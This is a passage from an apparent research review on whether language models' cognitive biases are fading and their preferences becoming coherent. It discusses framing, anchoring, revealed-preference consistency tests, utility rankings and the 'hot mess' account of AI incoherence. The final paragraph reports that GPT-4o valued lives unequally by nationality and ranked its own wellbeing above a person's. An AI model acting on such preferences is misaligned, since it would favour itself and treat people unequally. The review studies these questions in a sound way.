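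These results rule out a large benefit from reasoning over the range tested, but a modest one could have gone unnoticed. There were only five scenarios per bias, and no model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any scenario. Even an unbiased model would score above zero on the measure of bias size, because two sets of ten answers will differ somewhat by chance. The measure also includes the loss aversion scenarios, where a consistent preference counts as bias and there may be nothing for reasoning to correct. The token counts cover only private reasoning, so a model with reasoning switched off could still have written some steps in its answer.

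In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about framing. They tested 45 models on eight biases, collecting more than 2.8 million responses, and scored each model by the share of its answers that were unbiased. The table compares four ordinary models with reasoning models of the same size and family that DeepSeek trained on R1's output.

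| Family and size | Framing, ordinary | Framing, reasoning | Anchoring, ordinary | Anchoring, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The reasoning models were much less affected by framing in three of the four pairs, while their anchoring scores hardly changed. The anchoring result matches Kraishan's, so the two studies differ only on framing.

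The type of question could explain that disagreement. Knipper and colleagues give the example of choosing between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. Subtracting 11% from 100% shows that the first surgeon has an 89% success rate and is the better choice. Reasoning helps with this kind of correction, just as written steps helped GPT-4 avoid a few traps in 2023. The delivery service has no correct rating, and the model never sees both descriptions in one conversation, so it could reason at length about the late parcels without finding any reason to doubt its rating.

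The scoring may also have exaggerated the gain. Knipper and colleagues used a program to infer each choice from the wording of a free-text answer, and responses it classed as unrelated counted as unbiased. They also tested mostly smaller models, which had more room to improve. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, had the best framing score, 0.94, but GPT-4.1 reached 0.81 without extended reasoning.

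Wang and Zhang found a similar difference in their vote. In models without visible reasoning, the group wording raised support for B from 5% to 81%. In models with visible reasoning, support rose only from almost nothing to 25%. Some other difference between the two sets of models could explain this. The 1,000-token limit may also have cut off some reasoning models before they answered, which would have counted as not choosing B. If the difference is real, the reasoning models may have worked out that A is always safe for the person choosing it.

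### Instructions and earlier messages

Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This lowered the anchoring score in all five scenarios, but the average reduction was only 0.015, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect, and was not quite statistically significant.

General warnings can even make performance worse. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 on items from the same benchmark. Prompts meant to reduce bias lowered the models' scores on judgment tasks, which included anchoring, by 4.4 percentage points, but greatly reduced their tendency to choose whichever option came first.

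An earlier message in the conversation can affect a model's biases as much as an instruction. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) put a neutral user message before the benchmark's questions, and seven of the eight models became more biased. The average size of the nine biases rose from 0.35 to 0.44 in a small Llama model, but fell from 0.39 to 0.29 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the one exception. Anchoring hardly changed, but the results show that a model's score on an isolated prompt may not predict its behavior in a longer conversation.

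### The order of the evidence

Changing the order of evidence, much like changing its frame, leaves the content the same, so by Bayes' law it should not change what a reader believes. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six simplified Polish criminal cases. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 read the evidence for and against the defendant in either order, then rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10. The researchers compared these ratings with those of Polish judges, lawyers and members of the public.

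People and both models gave higher ratings when the incriminating evidence came last. The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o, though still present, so this is one case where a newer model did improve. Telling the models to think carefully reduced the effect by 0.32 points in GPT-4o and made no reliable difference in GPT-5.2. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased the effect by 0.39 points. The models had to reply with only a number, so the experiment didn't test written reasoning.

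In some trials, the models also gave a rating halfway through. When the evidence of innocence came first, both models' final ratings were higher in these trials than when they gave only a final rating. Anchoring on the halfway rating should have kept the final one low, so a model that anchors on someone else's number evidently doesn't necessarily anchor on its own.

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They call their experiment a test of anchoring, although it varies the order of documents instead of mentioning a number. Each model had to answer a question about an invented world by searching a small collection of documents. It could make three moves, using each to search or to open a document. The first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer and one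 supporting a wrong answer, and the researchers swapped the positions of these two documents.

| Model | Rise in wrong answers when the misleading document came first | Rise when the model received all the evidence at once |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66 points | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 points | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26 points | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 points | 0 |

The order mattered a great deal when the models searched for themselves, but when they received everything at once, only one of the ten, Qwen3-Next, showed a clear effect. The researchers shuffled the remaining documents when they supplied all the evidence, so the two conditions differ in more than searching. The study also included Claude Fable 5, but too many of its responses were missing to show even the direction of its effect. None of these experiments covers GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

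Claude Opus 5 erred mostly because it stopped searching too soon. When the misleading document came first, it gave the wrong answer in 43% of the trials in which it never opened the correct document, and in none of the 58 trials in which it did. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always opened the correct document but gave the wrong answer in 69% of those trials.

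## Whether the change was a trend toward coherent preferences

ChatGPT and GPT-4 avoided errors that GPT-3 had made, but few people have argued outright that this was a step toward coherent preferences. The best evidence that models' preferences were becoming more coherent comes from other experiments, which tested choices directly.

### Who drew the conclusion

Among those who studied the trick questions, Hagendorff and Fabi came closest to describing a trend toward coherent preferences. In their preprint, they called the later models "hyperrational" and reported "a remarkable increase in cognitive capabilities". They also pointed out that people who do well on the CRT and semantic illusions tend to make more rational decisions in general. But they made no claim about the models' preferences.

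Later writers have applied the finding more broadly than the study supports. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, cite the published version of the study to support the statement that newer models show fewer cognitive biases, but their main example of such a bias is framing, which the study didn't test.

The claim that preferences become coherent has a different source. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They found "high degrees of structural coherence" and reported that this "emerges with scale". *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing advanced AI, repeats the claim in nearly the same words. A poster by Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues extends it with arrows from "Coherent world models + Coherent Preferences" to "Expected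 utility Maximisation" and then to "Many risks". Their experiment covered only the world-model part, testing the consistency of models' beliefs.

Forum posts about GPT-4 mostly took the opposite view. *We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational* argues that language models only emulate the rationality they have seen in text, so they may stop at any time and emulate something else. *ChatGPT challenges the case for human irrationality* reports that GPT-4 still made several human errors. In one test, it had to estimate the probability that a bag held twice as many red marbles as green, rather than the reverse. Each red marble drawn doubles the odds of the red bag and each green one halves them, so after ten of each, the probability should be back at 50%. GPT-4 ended at 61.5% when the early draws were mostly red and at 35% when they were mostly green.

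In a later discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* described an old assumption that models "will necessarily get more coherent as they get smarter (and larger)". The commenter attributed this view to others and noted that critics thought it unproven. None of these writers argued directly that the disappearance of the trick-question errors showed coherent preferences, so the case for that conclusion has to be assembled from several studies.

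### Budget choices

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, 100 points to divide between two goods at stated prices. They used four pairs of goods:

- two risky assets
- money today and money in a month
- money for oneself and money for a stranger
- meat and tomatoes

One test had 25 such choices at randomly generated prices. The researchers gave it to the model 100 times for each pair of goods, and they also recruited 347 Americans to make the same kinds of choices.

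No single division of the points is a mistake, because people have different tastes, but a set of choices can still contradict itself. Suppose someone has 10 points to spend on goods A and B in two rounds.

| Round | Price of A | Price of B | Bundle chosen | Its cost | Cost of the other round's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 of A, 4 of B | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 of A, 2 of B | 10 | 8 |

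In round 1, this person could have bought the second bundle and kept 2 in change, but chose the first. If more of a good is always better, they must strictly prefer the first bundle. In round 2, they could have bought the first bundle with money left over, but chose the second, so by the same reasoning they must strictly prefer the second, which contradicts the preference from round 1.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those across a longer chain of choices. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous, concave and increasing utility function could have produced them all.

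The consistency score measures how bad the contradictions are. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) defines it by shrinking every budget to a fraction e of its size and ignoring any alternative that the smaller budget couldn't buy. In the example, each round shows a strict preference only while the other bundle costs less than the shrunken budget:

8 < 10e, or e > 0.8

At e = 0.8, the other bundle costs exactly the shrunken budget, so the choices could come from someone who likes the two bundles equally. The contradiction disappears, so the score is 0.8. In effect, the chooser may have wasted up to a fifth of the money. A score of 1 normally means the choices contain no contradictions.

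| Average score | Risk | Time | Social | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, standard prices | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| People, standard prices | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, prices turned around | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, list of 11 options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

With standard prices, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people on all four pairs. Luck can't explain this, because 99.9% of simulated choosers who picked at random violated GARP.

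In the third row, the prompt said how many points one unit would cost, whereas the standard prompt said how many units one point would buy. The budgets were the same, but the model's scores fell sharply, which is a failure of invariance much like a framing effect. In the social choices, the model tended to give a person more when each unit for that person cost more. People's scores also fell in some conditions, but by less.

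The model's high scores may also say little about preferences. Chen, Liu and colleagues estimated the utility function that best fitted its choices, which for equally valued goods has the form

U = (½a^ρ + ½b^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where a and b are the amounts of the two goods and ρ measures how readily the chooser swaps one for the other. For GPT-3.5, ρ was 0.49 for risk, 0.47 for time, 0.52 for social choices and 0.49 for food. For people, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.98. If ρ is exactly ½, the best choice is to divide the points in proportion to what each point buys. When a point buys two units of meat or one of tomatoes, for example, two-thirds of the points go to meat.

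GPT-3.5 could therefore have made nearly all its choices by applying the same arithmetic to the numbers in the prompt, whatever the goods were. The researchers don't propose this, but it would help explain why the model did so much worse when the prices were written differently. They suggest that unfamiliar wording pushed the model toward an even split. But spending half the points on each good every time would earn a perfect score, so the model can't have done that reliably.

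More fundamentally, the study tested only one model, which limits its value as evidence of a trend. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds the same mixture across this kind of research, with models that look rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others.

### Rankings of 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues provide the best evidence of a trend, because they compared 23 models of very different ability. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

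They then looked for a set of utilities that would reproduce those probabilities. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the model should prefer x to y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the gap into a probability using the normal curve. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both variances are ½, the probability is about 84%. The better these utilities predict a model's choices, the closer its preferences are to a single ranking.

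The fit improved as models scored higher on MMLU, the exam in academic subjects. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, also became rarer. In the largest models, they occurred in less than 1% of triples of options. Random answers would produce them in 25%, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. Stronger models also gave gambles values closer to the average utility of their outcomes, which expected utility theory says the values should equal.

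These rankings matched the models' answers less well on open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-ranked option somewhat more than 60% of the time.

Newer models have coherent rankings too. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven of them, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, in four subject areas. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing, yet these preferences did not act as incentives when the models worked on other tasks. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) similarly finds that preferences inferred from choices under uncertainty predict a model's later actions much better than its stated preferences do. Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on stated preferences.

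Beliefs seem to have become more consistent as well. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), the paper behind the poster by Imran and colleagues, compares how far a piece of evidence should change a model's odds with how far it does. For two rival hypotheses, Bayes' law gives

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. The researchers elicited all three quantities from each model in separate conversations, then correlated the expected changes with the actual changes. In five families of base models, the correlation was higher for larger and more capable models.

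These results are serious evidence of a trend toward coherent preferences. Expected utility theory requires consistent beliefs and consistent preferences, and more capable models did better on measures of both.

One result in *Utility Engineering* is evidence against a trend toward coherent preferences, though the paper presents it as a sign of concern for the future. Models chose between $1,000 now and a different sum after one to 60 months. Larger models' choices were closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward after n periods is divided by 1 + kn, and further from a constant discount rate. Hyperbolic discounting produces the reversal that Bini and colleagues tested. With k = 0.2 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth $91.67 today, so $100 today is better. But $100 in 30 days is worth $14.29 today and $110 in 31 days is worth $15.28, so the larger sum is better. Every choice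 in *Utility Engineering* included an immediate sum, so the experiment could not show such reversals directly. Still, the larger models were closer to a human pattern that is usually considered inconsistent.

### Correct answers and consistent choices

A model can get the bat and ball problem right with a single answer, but coherence depends on whether its answers to many questions are consistent with each other. Learning enough correct answers will make a model's beliefs consistent, because true statements never contradict each other, but preferences have no correct answers to learn.

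People who resist the traps also tend to decide better elsewhere, perhaps because they check their first thoughts in both cases, but this correlation need not hold for machines that acquired their abilities in another way. GPT-4 is a counterexample. In Chen and Kirshner's tests for managers, it solved every CRT item but advised against both buying and selling the same raffle ticket for $2. Bini and colleagues found a split between belief and preference questions, which suggests that this was not an isolated case.

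*Utility Engineering* avoids this objection because its evidence concerns relations among choices. But it mostly measures whether a ranking contains cycles, and a ranking without cycles can still change with the wording. Someone could rank the disease programs consistently when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and also rank them consistently, but in a different order, when the outcomes are described as deaths.

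The method also hides inconsistency when a model always picks the first option, because combining the two orders then gives 50% for each outcome, which looks like indifference. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had stronger preferences even after this averaging, so the order must have affected their choices less. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that preferences also stayed coherent when the questions were translated into seven languages, rephrased or preceded by unrelated text. However, the same paper found that the deployment context can change a model's preferences. A model may therefore have a coherent ranking in each context but no single stable ranking across them.

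Two other studies from 2026 found failures that a test for cycles would miss. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, models choosing between investment portfolios satisfied most of the axioms of utility theory. But some favoured one of two identical portfolios, and adding an irrelevant option could change the models' choices, as in the decoy effect.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to put a monetary value on a person's preferences. If the person would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, they should accept $20 to exchange the first for the second. The models' figures were not consistent in this way, and the researchers conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise them. A model can evidently rank outcomes consistently and still be inconsistent about how much better one is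 than another.

### The shape of the curve and its causes

The human-like errors also became more common before they became rare, so the trend is a poor basis for forecasting. Extrapolating from the GPT-3 models in 2022 would have predicted even more of them. A low rate of intuitive errors doesn't show that a model is coherent either, since the small babbage model made fewer than text-davinci-003 but mostly failed to understand the questions.

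Excluding the smallest models as too weak to test is reasonable, but it leaves only the later decline, which consists of ChatGPT and GPT-4, two models that one company released about four months apart. The 23 models in *Utility Engineering* are a much better basis for a trend.

Neither set of results shows that scale was the cause. Hagendorff and Fabi list architecture, size, training data, tuning and human feedback as things that changed as language models developed, and OpenAI did not publish enough to separate their effects. Mazeika and colleagues write that coherence "emerges with scale", but many of their graphs plot it against MMLU scores. Models with higher scores are usually larger, but they are often also newer and more thoroughly tuned.

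Imran and colleagues removed one of these factors by testing only base models. But the larger models in a family may have been trained on more text, and the study tested beliefs rather than preferences. Researchers could isolate scale by training models of several sizes on the same text, tuning them in the same way and then testing their preferences.

For a forecast, the cause may not matter, because coherence could continue to rise if developers keep increasing size, data and tuning together. But these factors may not all increase coherence. Itzhak and colleagues found stronger certainty and decoy effects in some models after tuning, so a change in how developers tune their models could reverse the trend.

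### The hot mess argument

Some researchers, including Sohl-Dickstein (2023), expect smarter agents to usually act less coherently than simpler ones. He called this the hot mess theory when he published it in March 2023, the month GPT-4 was released. He observed that people are the smartest creatures on Earth and constantly undermine their own goals. He also argued that serving a single goal is an extremely strong constraint, which becomes harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex.

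To test the idea, he asked colleagues with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning to rank 60 entities, including animals, famous people, organisations and AI models. Five ranked the entities by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. The instructions described coherence partly as how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour. None of the colleagues knew the hypothesis. Within each category, the entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent were those that the second group ranked as less coherent.

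The survey measured opinions, and Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. He also suggested that people may fail to understand the goals of smarter creatures and mistake their plans for confusion. For example, a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but do many more things that people can't interpret.

A less coherent system could also be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein treats effectiveness as roughly capability multiplied by the share of that capability that serves a consistent goal. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while the share falls from 90% to 30%, effectiveness still rises from 9 to 30.

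Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. They asked models the same questions at least 30 times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Here, bias means a consistent tendency toward a wrong answer, and variance means that answers differ from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. It can rise while a model improves, if bias falls by a larger proportion than variance does.

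| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Stronger model | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 80% |

The loss of the human-like errors could have had this effect by itself. A model that outputs "10 cents" every time is wrong because of bias. If training removes that error and leaves only occasional arithmetic mistakes, the remaining errors will be fewer but less consistent.

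The clearest result was that error-incoherence was higher on questions that required longer reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models answered science questions, and some also fixed software or answered questions about AI safety. The questions that required longer reasoning were also harder, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same science question. The longer attempts were less consistent, although about as accurate.

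Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but slightly less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. In larger networks, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the right goal before learning to pursue it consistently.

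*Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* argues that the hot mess paper's abstract emphasises the exceptions, since coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most of the experiments. It also criticises the paper's measure of coherence, which would rate a broken model that gives the same answer to every question as perfectly coherent. A commenter added that the measure would treat acting at random as incoherent, even in games where that is the best strategy.

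Members of the research team replied in the comments. One agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and preferred "cross-sample error-consistency", and they revised the summary on Anthropic's research blog. Another defended the main conclusion that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less incoherent.

That conclusion is compatible with the findings in *Utility Engineering*, because error-incoherence does not measure preferences. Most of the tasks have a correct answer, and calculating error-incoherence always requires a target. A model that prefers x to y, y to z and z to x on every attempt has no variance, but its preferences are incoherent. The experiments are better evidence against the broader expectation that smarter models will become consistent in everything they do.

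In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist discusses another kind of coherence, that of the characters AI assistants present. To nostalgebraist, these characters feel less unified as the models become more capable.

### Fewer biases and better decisions

Even if newer models are less biased, their decisions may not be better. Dentella and colleagues question an assumption behind efforts to remove cognitive biases from language models, that biases only do harm. Their example is a framing effect, in which people prefer a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate to one described as having a 10% death rate. But a doctor may choose the positive wording because the treatment compares well with the alternatives, and a patient who responds to the wording is then using real information.

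The other assumption, that a model without biases would be neutral, is doubtful. Suppose a self-driving car is about to hit three pedestrians and could turn and hit one instead. A car biased toward inaction will carry on, and removing the bias will make it turn. Either way, someone has made a moral choice about what the car should do. The same problem applies to the omission bias that Cheung and colleagues found in chatbots.

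The argument is persuasive for biases like these, where people disagree about the right standard. It does not apply to the CRT, because 10 cents is always the wrong answer to the question about the ball's price. It is also weaker for the disease problem, because an experimenter chose the wording, which adds no information about the programs if both descriptions use "exactly". Dentella and colleagues report no experiment in which a less biased model made worse decisions.

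Mazeika and colleagues supply a more troubling example, in which the preferences are coherent but objectionable. They asked GPT-4o to compare outcomes involving different numbers of lives in different countries, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Setting the curves for two countries equal shows how many lives in one country the model values as much as a given number in the other. By this calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Greater consistency would not correct these preferences, and could lead a model to act on them more reliably.
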